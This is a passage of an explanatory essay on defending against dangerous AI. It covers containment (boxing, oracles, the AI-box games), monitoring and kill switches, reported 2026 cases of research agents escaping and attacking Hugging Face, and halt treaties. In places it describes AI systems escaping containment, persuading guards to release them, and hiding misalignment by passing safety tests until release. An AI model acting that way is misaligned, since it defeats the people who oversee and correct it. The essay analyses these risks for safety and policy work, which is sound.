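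All parties would also have to deploy their defences together. People can design such systems before anyone can build them, which leaves time to agree on a plan, but whoever can build them first may be tempted to attack. Even parties that want peace may attack out of fear that others will. Peterson and colleagues say they see no simple answer.

A balance of power also requires that no single AI be strong enough to dominate. Peterson and colleagues think a gradual rise, with many AIs emerging side by side, would be safer, but they agree with Bostrom that a sudden rise is more likely. By their own account, then, people would have to create the balance deliberately.

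Finally, people would need something to trade once nobody paid for their skills. Peterson and colleagues favour Drexler's "Inheritance Day", on which everyone then alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space. Those shares would be worth something only as long as the AIs, or whoever controlled them, respected human property.

The blockchain platform Ethereum is a small example of computers that check one another. Many computers keep the same record, so a large majority of participants would have to act in a visibly illegitimate way to cheat the platform itself. In 2016, hackers diverted about $60 million from the DAO, a flawed program running on Ethereum, without breaking Ethereum itself. Participants then changed the software to undo the theft. Peterson and colleagues call this reversal a terrible precedent, because nobody was supposed to be able to override the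 system. The reversal also shows that people can sometimes undo an attack that the rules allowed, if enough of them notice and agree.

People disagree about how many AIs would be best. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many to one. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, a single winner has only that chance, while about a tenth of a large population would be on the side of people. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But if they all share the same training and faults, that chance could fall to 10 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people might die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

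*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that even if people can control superintelligences, humanity could probably survive only a few of them, controlled by a few governments. If each controller had a 1 percent chance per year of starting a catastrophic attack, the yearly risk would be about 5 percent with five controllers and 63 percent with a hundred. Those figures assume that no controller can stop another. If the AIs could restrain one another, as Peterson and colleagues hope, adding more might reduce the risk.

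### Defenders have to obey the law

Filters and secure software raise few legal problems, but an AI that searches for dangerous AIs and disables them raises many. Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that hunt wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo replied that societies sometimes have to hunt the wolves. They pursue murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that society can perhaps tolerate misalignment in weaker AIs but not in the most powerful ones.

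Peterson and colleagues propose a way to watch for weapons without giving anyone that much power. Automated monitors would watch one another and reveal information to people only when a warning sign agreed in advance appears. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started an early system of this kind called ThinThread. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. People who accept a defender's powers because of its safeguards may therefore later lose the safeguards while the powers remain.

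Barten and Martin argue that obeying the law puts a defending AI at a serious disadvantage. An attacker can copy itself onto any server it breaks into, hire helpers with stolen money and manipulate people into serving it. A defender that follows its owners' instructions must obey the law because its owners must. A security company's AI, for example, can protect its clients' computers but may have no right to touch the attacker's copies elsewhere. Unless the attacking AI's owner gives permission to stop it, perhaps only the police could act, and only if the AI had broken a law.

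A defender that ignored these legal limits would create a new danger, and the more powerful it was, the more its lawbreaking would alarm people. Barten and Martin imagine a backlash so strong that the AI would have to take over the world to keep operating even slightly outside the law. If a government had the strongest aligned AI, the AI could legally do more, but everyone else would have to trust that government.

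Lawful defenders have money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Banks can freeze an attacker's accounts, and cloud companies can shut down its servers. These advantages help little while the attacker stays hidden. They could be decisive once people identify it, unless it has already gained enough control to ignore them.

Barten and Martin also consider having aligned AIs take the legal business that could otherwise fund an attacker. They doubt this would be enough, since the attacker could still steal or commit fraud, and a takeover might need little money anyway.

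Legal delays add to the time a defence takes, D in the formula. A two-day wait for a court order would hardly matter against an attacker that needs a year to build factories, but it would matter a great deal against the AI agents that GreyNoise tracked in 2026, which made their first break-in within four hours. Legislators could shorten the delay by deciding in advance who may order a server disconnected, for how long, and which judge reviews the order afterwards. Disconnecting servers in another country would still require that country's agreement.

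## Can a dangerous AI be contained where it is built?

A developer knows where its AI is running and can disconnect its own servers without a court order or another country's consent. Containment also requires securing far fewer places than defence, which has to protect every hospital and power station. People debated whether containment could work long before any AI needed it.

### Boxes and oracles

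In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed several ways to limit what an AI can do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises them. "Boxing" restricts the AI's contact with the world, for example by putting its computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. "Stunting" means running it on slow hardware or giving it poor data. A tripwire shuts it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. People could also make the AI depend on a reward that they control, though it might not trust them to provide it.

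Another proposal is an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. They class confinement as an external constraint and oracles as a form of internal design. A well-designed oracle should have no wish to escape, which a confined AI may have. That is hard to guarantee, because more resources help with almost any aim. Even an AI that wanted only to answer accurately could do better with more computers.

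Sotala and Yampolskiy nonetheless count both ideas among the most promising for the medium term, along with regulation, merging people with machines, and building weaknesses into an AI's motivation. But they treat containment as a stopgap, and for the long term they prefer AIs that learn human values or have human-like minds.

### The people outside the box

An oracle needs someone to read its answers, and critics have long considered that person the weak point. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 by playing a boxed AI in text conversations with volunteers who were determined to keep it in. The first two let him out. He later played three more games for money, winning one and losing two. The games show that a person playing the AI can sometimes persuade a guard to release it, but five games are far too few to estimate how often a guard would give in. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret,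 so nobody else can study how he did it.

A developer could require several people to approve any release, but a hostile oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might do harm without being released. For example, it could design a harmful vaccine that people then manufacture.

Shorter answers reduce this danger. Ten yes-or-no answers can convey only 1,024 different messages, too few to describe a complicated machine, while a ten-page report could describe one in detail. But even one false "yes" could kill many people if the question was whether a vaccine is safe. People could accept only answers they can check, such as formal proofs, but they would then have to give up most advice about medicine or politics.

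Every restriction therefore makes the AI less useful, which gives its owner reason to loosen the restrictions. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect strong economic pressure to replace workers with machines, which requires letting the machines act. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. Because speed was profitable, traders had let software act faster than a supervisor could respond.

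### Does mathematics rule out containment?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their argument rests on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

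The argument about harm takes four steps:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect checker, which always reports correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a second program that runs T in isolation and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Applying the checker to the second program would therefore reveal whether T stops. No procedure can do that for every T, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

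For example, suppose T searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. The checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, to determine whether the second program was safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence could run any program, so nobody could compute in every case whether it would do harm. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. This means no general test could always recognise a superintelligence.

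The proofs are sound, but they rule out much less than the paper's title suggests. In one of the paper's examples, no procedure can decide for every password checker whether it accepts exactly one password. Yet programmers can easily write a checker that accepts exactly one and prove that it does, because they can choose a program they understand instead of judging every possible one.

Another of the paper's examples is the "busy beaver," a program that writes the most symbols of any program of its size that eventually stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best known five-state program, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because mathematicians could not prove that about 40 others would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and confirmed that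 it was, with a machine-checked proof.

A checker can also err on the side of caution. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. Without the second requirement, a developer could contain the machine by blocking every action that nobody had proved safe. That would also block many harmless and useful actions, so the theorem is partly a mathematical version of the trade-off between isolation and usefulness.

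The theorem also doesn't show that isolation fails, because the second step of its proof assumes that T can do no harm while it runs in isolation. Unlike the idealised machine in the proof, a real computer has cables, staff and a power supply, but whether an AI can exploit them is an engineering question.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, while a superintelligence fighting epidemics would take in information about the whole world. This objection is stronger than the theorem because nobody knows how to specify "does no harm" formally. But verification has spread well beyond train schedules since 2016, and engineers could verify the container instead of the AI. A proof that a small program never passes a message to the network would hold no matter how intelligent the AI was,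 as long as the hardware and staff behaved as assumed.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, but doubt that this practical confidence should extend to a superintelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a requirement short of proof. Before continuing a major training run, a developer would have to present a structured argument about the risks, backed by evidence. OpenAI calls full safety cases something to aim for, and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

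### Containment in 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the suit alleges more than 80 escapes in all. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

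OpenAI spent the following weeks rebuilding its research systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and that the stricter standards brought "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring alone needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. A rival that skipped monitoring could do a fifth more work on the same computers, which is one reason a careful company might want everyone to follow the same rules.

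OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. This time, OpenAI's own monitors detected the problem.

On 18 November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Models in research now train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's models keep testing the barriers by trying to get out. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The most capable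 research models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable, so disabling it would not free them from control. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach, and says the July incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

Thirty-five seconds would amount to about 23 hours for an AI thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person, like those in *AI 2027*. The delay before anyone gives the order matters more. In August, OpenAI was aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. At the same speed, that hour would amount to 100 days. The automatic pause avoids most of this delay, but only if the monitors detect a problem.

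Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Verma (2026) likewise argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. The July attack fits this argument, if OpenAI did learn of it from the victim.

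### How capable an AI could containment hold?

Containment is most useful against AIs that are no better than good human experts. An escape by such an AI is serious, but outsiders can notice it, as Hugging Face did, and the developer can repair the barrier and try again. The one-try argument doesn't yet apply, because an escaped AI at this level would still have to find money, servers and helpers before it could threaten everyone.

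An AI somewhat more capable than the best human experts would probably find flaws that the designers of complicated barriers had missed. Simple barriers should last longer. An AI cannot send messages through a network cable that isn't there, and it has fewer ways to escape a sealed room than to attack a civilisation. It would also have to avoid detection on every attempt. The people who use its answers would become an easier target than the barriers.

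Nobody could be confident of having thought of every way a superintelligence with an enormous lead might escape. A developer might isolate it completely, but then it would be useless. If anyone used its answers to make important decisions, the isolation would offer little protection.

Containment also has to work everywhere and keep working. Suppose that five developers each have a 97 percent chance of containing their AIs in any one year, and that failures are independent. The chance of at least one escape is 14 percent in the first year and 53 percent over five years. No one can contain an open-weight model, so containing the strongest closed model keeps its hacking abilities from becoming widely available only until open models catch up.

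A developer may also release a dangerous AI deliberately. At OpenAI, once a research model passes its safety tests, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems, and it may later be released to the public. A misaligned AI that recognised the tests could behave well until its release. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does not need to break out because the government trusts it and gives it power. A barrier around a research computer would not stop people from gradually becoming dependent on the AIs they had released, a danger that Sotala and Yampolskiy also saw.

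### Why a sceptic might still want it

Even someone who expects containment to fail eventually could value the time it gains. In that time, defenders could repair more software, alignment researchers could study a misaligned AI while it was still too weak to do irreparable harm, and governments could negotiate a halt.

A contained AI that tries to escape also gives people evidence. In *AI 2027*, monitoring records of an escape attempt might have changed two of the committee's six votes for keeping Agent-4 in use. OpenAI did pause its strongest models after the September incident, when its own monitors provided the evidence. It is much less certain that the company would stop for longer than eleven days with a rival two months behind.

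## Could work on defences make a catastrophe more likely?

A developer whose barriers hold has a good reason to train a more powerful AI behind them. If the barriers later fail, the AI that escapes will be more dangerous than the one they first held. Some philosophers think much AI safety work has this effect.

### The climber and the chalk

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) compares safety work to helping a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so an onlooker should refuse and let her break a few bones now.

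Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be at the first failure, the worse you should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power you should expect AI to have at the first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

"Failure" means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If all four premises hold, people should not take the safety measures.

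The argument's strength depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll rises tenfold each year. A measure that delays the first failure by three years raises the toll to 10 million. The measure would reduce expected deaths only if it had more than a 99.9 percent chance of preventing the failure altogether. If the toll rose by only 10 percent a year, a 25 percent chance would be enough.

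The argument also weakens if the damage has a limit. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. If the first failure would already kill everyone, delaying it would give people more years to live without making the outcome worse. However, Cappelen and colleagues point out that an AI might do worse things than kill people.

### Which premise is false?

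One could reject the conclusion by denying that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would then have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it will. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Second, getting close to perfect safety takes ever greater precision, while causing damage takes none. Third, even if AI strengthened both sides equally, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one bad period might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

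These are reasons to expect eventual failure if some risk always remains. A constant 1 percent risk each year adds up to 63 percent over a century. But if the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every year, the total would never reach 10 percent. The disagreement is about whether human error would eventually stop the yearly risk from falling. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the paper overlooks the central safety proposal, which is to halt AI development and so avoid needing the defences.

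A different reply is to put a net under the climber, which corresponds to defence against an AI that is already acting. The net makes a fall less harmful, so a higher fall is not necessarily worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for ordinary measures, such as an antiviral drug for a virus that people know is coming, unless the measures encourage faster AI development. They doubt that it would work against a final catastrophe, because undoing harm is harder than causing it, just as cancelling a ripple in a pond would take much finer control than making one with a stone.

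They add that softening failures may also change when failures happen. With the tenfold growth above, a failure in the third year would kill 1 million people. If the failure were instead equally likely to come in the first or fifth year, it would kill about 50 million on average, because a fifth-year failure would kill 100 million.

An air filter in a school seems unlikely to change much when the first failure comes, since it doesn't make any AI more powerful. It could do so only by changing whether an event counts as a failure. If filters kept an outbreak to 5,000 deaths, it would no longer count, and the first failure would come later and be worse. That matters only if 10,000 deaths would have persuaded people to change course and 5,000 would not. Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures such as locking your door, because a lock does not help anyone develop more dangerous methods of burglary.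 They also accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could grab one as she fell.

Another reply is that defences should be judged by their effect on total harm, not by how bad the first failure is. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but you should obviously still do it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but answer that nobody can be so sure what will follow an AI disaster, since losing the village might have led the town to protect itself.

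### Do people need a warning?

There is a literature on the idea that a small disaster might prevent a larger one. Cappelen and Hawthorne, with Simon Goldstein, proposed "accident leveraging", which means using an AI accident to win support for a ban on dangerous research. They observed that work to prevent accidents may make a ban less likely. In a later reply to critics, they explained that they want people to be ready to act when an accident happens, and that they do not support causing accidents or allowing them to happen.

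Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that the right kind of accident will come. Companies could dismiss a small one as a fault they can fix, while a very large one might come too late to help. A deceptive AI might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, giving no warning. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about lost jobs. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in an industry.

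The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led OpenAI to pause some of its training, which suggests that an attack can serve as a warning without killing anyone. Defenders could therefore stop an attack and still preserve the warning, provided they record and publish what the AI tried to do.

### Smarter models as a defence

Developers may treat defence as a reason to go faster. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the need for defences against other AI was the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He says AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and defenders have a narrow window to secure the most important ones. He expects that people will also need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection.

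Pachocki is not calling for a race, and he writes that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness". He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer. He says OpenAI will hold back on its own if it needs to, but he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers have shared safety standards. He wants those standards to be mandatory and enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also asks governments to make international coordination a top priority.

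*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls the argument about defence circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. But the argument makes sense if somebody else will build the dangerous AI anyway. For example, defenders might be able to secure 5 percent of critical systems a month with today's models and 10 percent with the next model, which attackers would get six months after its release.

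| What developers do | Share of systems secure when attackers get the next model |
|---|---|
| One releases the next model now | 60% |
| All of them wait a year before releasing it | 100% |
| One waits, but a reckless rival gives attackers an equally good model in six months | 30% |

With these invented figures, hurrying helps defenders if rivals won't wait, but loses them valuable time if everyone would wait. Pachocki's call for shared standards therefore fits his argument better than Kahn suggests, since enforceable standards would remove much of the reason to hurry.

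OpenAI's own plans still favour speed. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, because he sees no other way to stay at the front of the field, but that greatly accelerating such research may not be the right choice for researchers collectively. Kahn reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The company also admitted it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on *An Alien Mind* praises the essay but observes that OpenAI and the other leading companies still plan by default to move quickly. It also quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee, who warned that it is hard to rely on every company to slow down voluntarily.

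Fear of losing may make this worse. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took more risks when they fell behind in a game where risky moves bring faster progress but also build up danger for the player. It cites earlier experiments in which people took greater risks when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the prize. A developer who thinks that only the first superintelligence can protect the world would see the AI race as a similar winner-takes-most contest.

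Work on defence also helps attackers when both need the same skill. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, wrote working exploits as well as finding flaws for defenders to fix, and open-weight models are only months behind it. A developer that trains a stronger model to defend people therefore also shortens the time until attackers can download a similar one. Giving today's models to more hospitals and software maintainers doesn't have this effect. Pachocki's narrow window is a better argument for widening access in this way than for training the next model, because he wants defenders to use the best models already available.

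Safety research is harder to separate from the race. Pachocki says progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to overall progress in AI. For example, training on human feedback was an alignment method that also made early AI assistants possible. A rule that allowed developers to build stronger models only for safety research might therefore permit much of what they already wanted to do.

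### Turning the defence around

Joy's fear that a nanotechnology immune system might attack its makers applies to any defence that can act everywhere. Kurzweil described a way to make nanobots safer, called a "broadcast architecture". Unlike a living cell, which carries all the instructions for copying itself, a nanobot would have to get some of them from a central source. People could then stop the copying by shutting off the source. Kurzweil admitted that a determined person could get around this safeguard. An attacker who took over the central source could also control every nanobot.

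A system that watched every laboratory and data centre in the world would have the same weakness. It could reveal someone building a forbidden AI or ordering the parts of a weapon. But an AI or a government that captured it would know where its opponents were and what they were preparing, which is one reason Buterin opposes central surveillance. The system would also have to be kept from hostile control for as long as the danger lasted. A 1 percent chance of hostile takeover each year would mean a chance of about 39 percent over 50 years.

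The damage an attacker can do by taking over a defence depends on what else the defence can do. An attacker who controls an air filter can switch it off, which leaves people about as exposed as they were without it. Someone who broke into OpenAI's Control Room could stop the company's models or block an order to halt them, which would be serious, but stopping a model doesn't give the intruder a weapon. An attacker could do more harm with an AI that has permission to enter other people's computers and disable rogue programs, because it could also disable hospitals. Similarly, a system that lets a company repair a billion phones overnight could be used to break them just as quickly.

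Designers can sometimes leave out the dangerous ability. Drexler, for example, imagined orbital weapons that could not tell one side's missiles from the other's. This is much harder for surveillance, because the information that exposes a secret weapons laboratory also exposes a secret opposition meeting.

### Do protective measures make people careless?

Even a defence that nobody could misuse might do harm if it made people feel too safe. A government that had paid for filters and masks might see less need to halt AI development. No experiment has tested this directly, but researchers have long studied "risk compensation", in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

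The economist Sam Peltzman applied the idea to cars in 1975, arguing that drivers would respond to safer cars by driving more aggressively. He concluded that American safety standards had no overall effect. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, others have since shown that his results were wrong. Research on bicycle helmets is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a study in which men, but not women, cycled faster with a helmet. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that helmets reduced injuries, with little sign of any negative effect.

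Covid-19 provided a much larger test. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to study what Americans did after their state or county required masks. People spent an average of 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. Yan and colleagues could not say whether transmission rose or fell as a result.

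Other studies found little or no compensation. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence either way. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments, they kept at least as much distance as before. The field experiments are probably the better guide, because they took place in real public places. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found some compensation but called it "at best partial", meaning it did not cancel the mask's benefit.

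If a defence makes people less careful, they are still safer than before unless their carelessness cancels its whole benefit. A defence that halves an attack's chance of success makes a catastrophe more likely only if people become so careless that the number of attacks more than doubles. A smaller increase can cancel the benefit of a defence against only one kind of attack. If an AI has five equally dangerous ways to attack and a defence halves the danger from one of them, the total danger falls by 10 percent, and about 11 percent more attacks would cancel that reduction.

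Studies of drivers and shoppers are also imperfect evidence of how voters and officials behave. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes reduce demand for laws. Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part.

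*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that a later team repeated the test and found no effect in its full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100. The evidence that false reassurance affects public opinion is therefore weak. If the original result is right, a joint promise by all the leading AI companies would be more likely to weaken support for a halt than one company's filters or secure software would.

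Honest testing can reduce the danger further. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* gives the example of fertilising the ocean with iron to absorb more carbon. Critics feared that field experiments would distract people from other climate measures. Instead, more than a dozen experiments cast doubt on the method, and policymakers and funders turned to more promising ones. The disappointing trials of lamps and filters in care homes could likewise cast doubt on clean-air technology and lead policymakers and funders to more promising measures, as long as the technology's promoters report the results.

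None of this evidence covers AI developers, whose carelessness would matter most. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money and a dangerous AI will arrive sooner. This is plausible for measures that make AI products more reliable. It is much less plausible that cleaner air in schools would lead investors to put money into an AI company.

### Which defences do these arguments count against?

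The table sorts some of the main measures by how strongly each argument applies. The entries are judgements.

| Measure | Does it let developers build stronger AI? | Does it require stronger AI? | What could someone who captured it do? | How much could it falsely reassure people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | Hardly | No | Switch it off | Somewhat, if they forget about food and water |
| Verified code in hospitals and power stations | Slightly, by making AI safer to use there | No, today's models can write many of the proofs | Little, unless they also control updates | Somewhat, if they forget what the proof leaves out |
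| Barriers around an AI in development | Yes | Partly, for monitoring | Release the AI or hide its behaviour | A great deal |
| More capable models for defenders | They are stronger AI | Yes | Attack with them | A great deal |
| Global monitoring | No, if it enforces a halt | Probably, to search so much information | Find and suppress opponents | A great deal, if a secret project escapes notice |

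The same technique can carry different risks depending on where it is used. A proof that a hospital pump never exceeds its dose limit does little to help anyone build a stronger AI. A similar proof about the software that keeps an AI off the internet could lead its developer to train a more powerful AI. The developer could avoid this by deciding beforehand how capable an AI it will contain with this software, and keeping to that limit even if the proof succeeds.

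Global monitoring is the hardest case, because a halt would need some of it. Inspectors who count advanced chips and measure data centres' electricity use would learn far less about ordinary people than a system that reads everyone's messages, so a hostile government would gain less by capturing the inspectors' records. But inspectors could miss a developer who needed fewer chips than they expected.

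## How should effort be divided between defence, containment and prevention?

Anyone who thinks no defence could hold against a superintelligence will want to put effort into alignment or into a halt to its development. MIRI's researchers doubt that alignment will be ready in time, so some of them have drafted a treaty for a halt.

### What a halt would involve

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They think a partial halt would gain little time. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore have to recruit or restrain everyone else.

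The treaty would limit how many arithmetic operations developers can use to train a model. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller runs freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a new model on that scale would break the limit. People could keep using existing models.

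Inspectors could enforce these limits because a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

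Counting chips would not be enough for long, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews and intelligence work.

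The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the offending project. The halt could last for decades. One possible condition for lifting it is years of proven success by alignment researchers.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would delay useful inventions, impose costs on industry and give governments powers they could abuse. They admit that the political will for it does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency measures. Their draft assumes that the halt comes before AI can do much of the work of AI research. If it came later, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which requires more intrusive inspection. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI agents, so if governments agreed to a halt now, they might need some of those controls from the start.

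The draft treaty also responds to people who would rather build defences. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect a period when attackers have AI good enough to break in and defenders have not finished their repairs. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but a much weaker reason to leave hospitals unprotected while diplomats negotiate.

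### Would governments keep to it?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The usual fear is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper cites earlier work that instead treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop as long as the other stops too.

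Which description fits depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a joint halt at 60, losing safely at 0 and a catastrophe at −100. If it thinks racing has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, breaking the agreement to halt is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100, or 80, which is better than the halt. If it puts the chance at 50 percent, breaking the agreement is worth 0, which is worse than the halt. With these invented values, the decision changes at 20 percent.

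Convincing evidence of danger could therefore help a treaty as much as inspectors would, but inspectors would still be necessary because suspicion alone could restart the race. At a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, a government that expects its rival to cheat has a payoff of −50 if it stops alone, compared with −25 if both race and have equal chances of winning.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They urge the United States to improve safety on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that could let a rival overtake it, start a war or cause everyone to lose control of the AI. However, they expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and so to see the danger as too small to justify a halt.

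### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a voluntary halt and would rely instead on the fear of sabotage. They argue that armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt, and that each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

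If the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence, China would have reason to disable it, because the United States could either use the AI to dominate China or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese programme. If both governments understand this, neither should start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

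Sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would find out what a rival was doing, and saboteurs could then secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, hackers could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, with missiles as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another beforehand, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also want data centres built far from cities.

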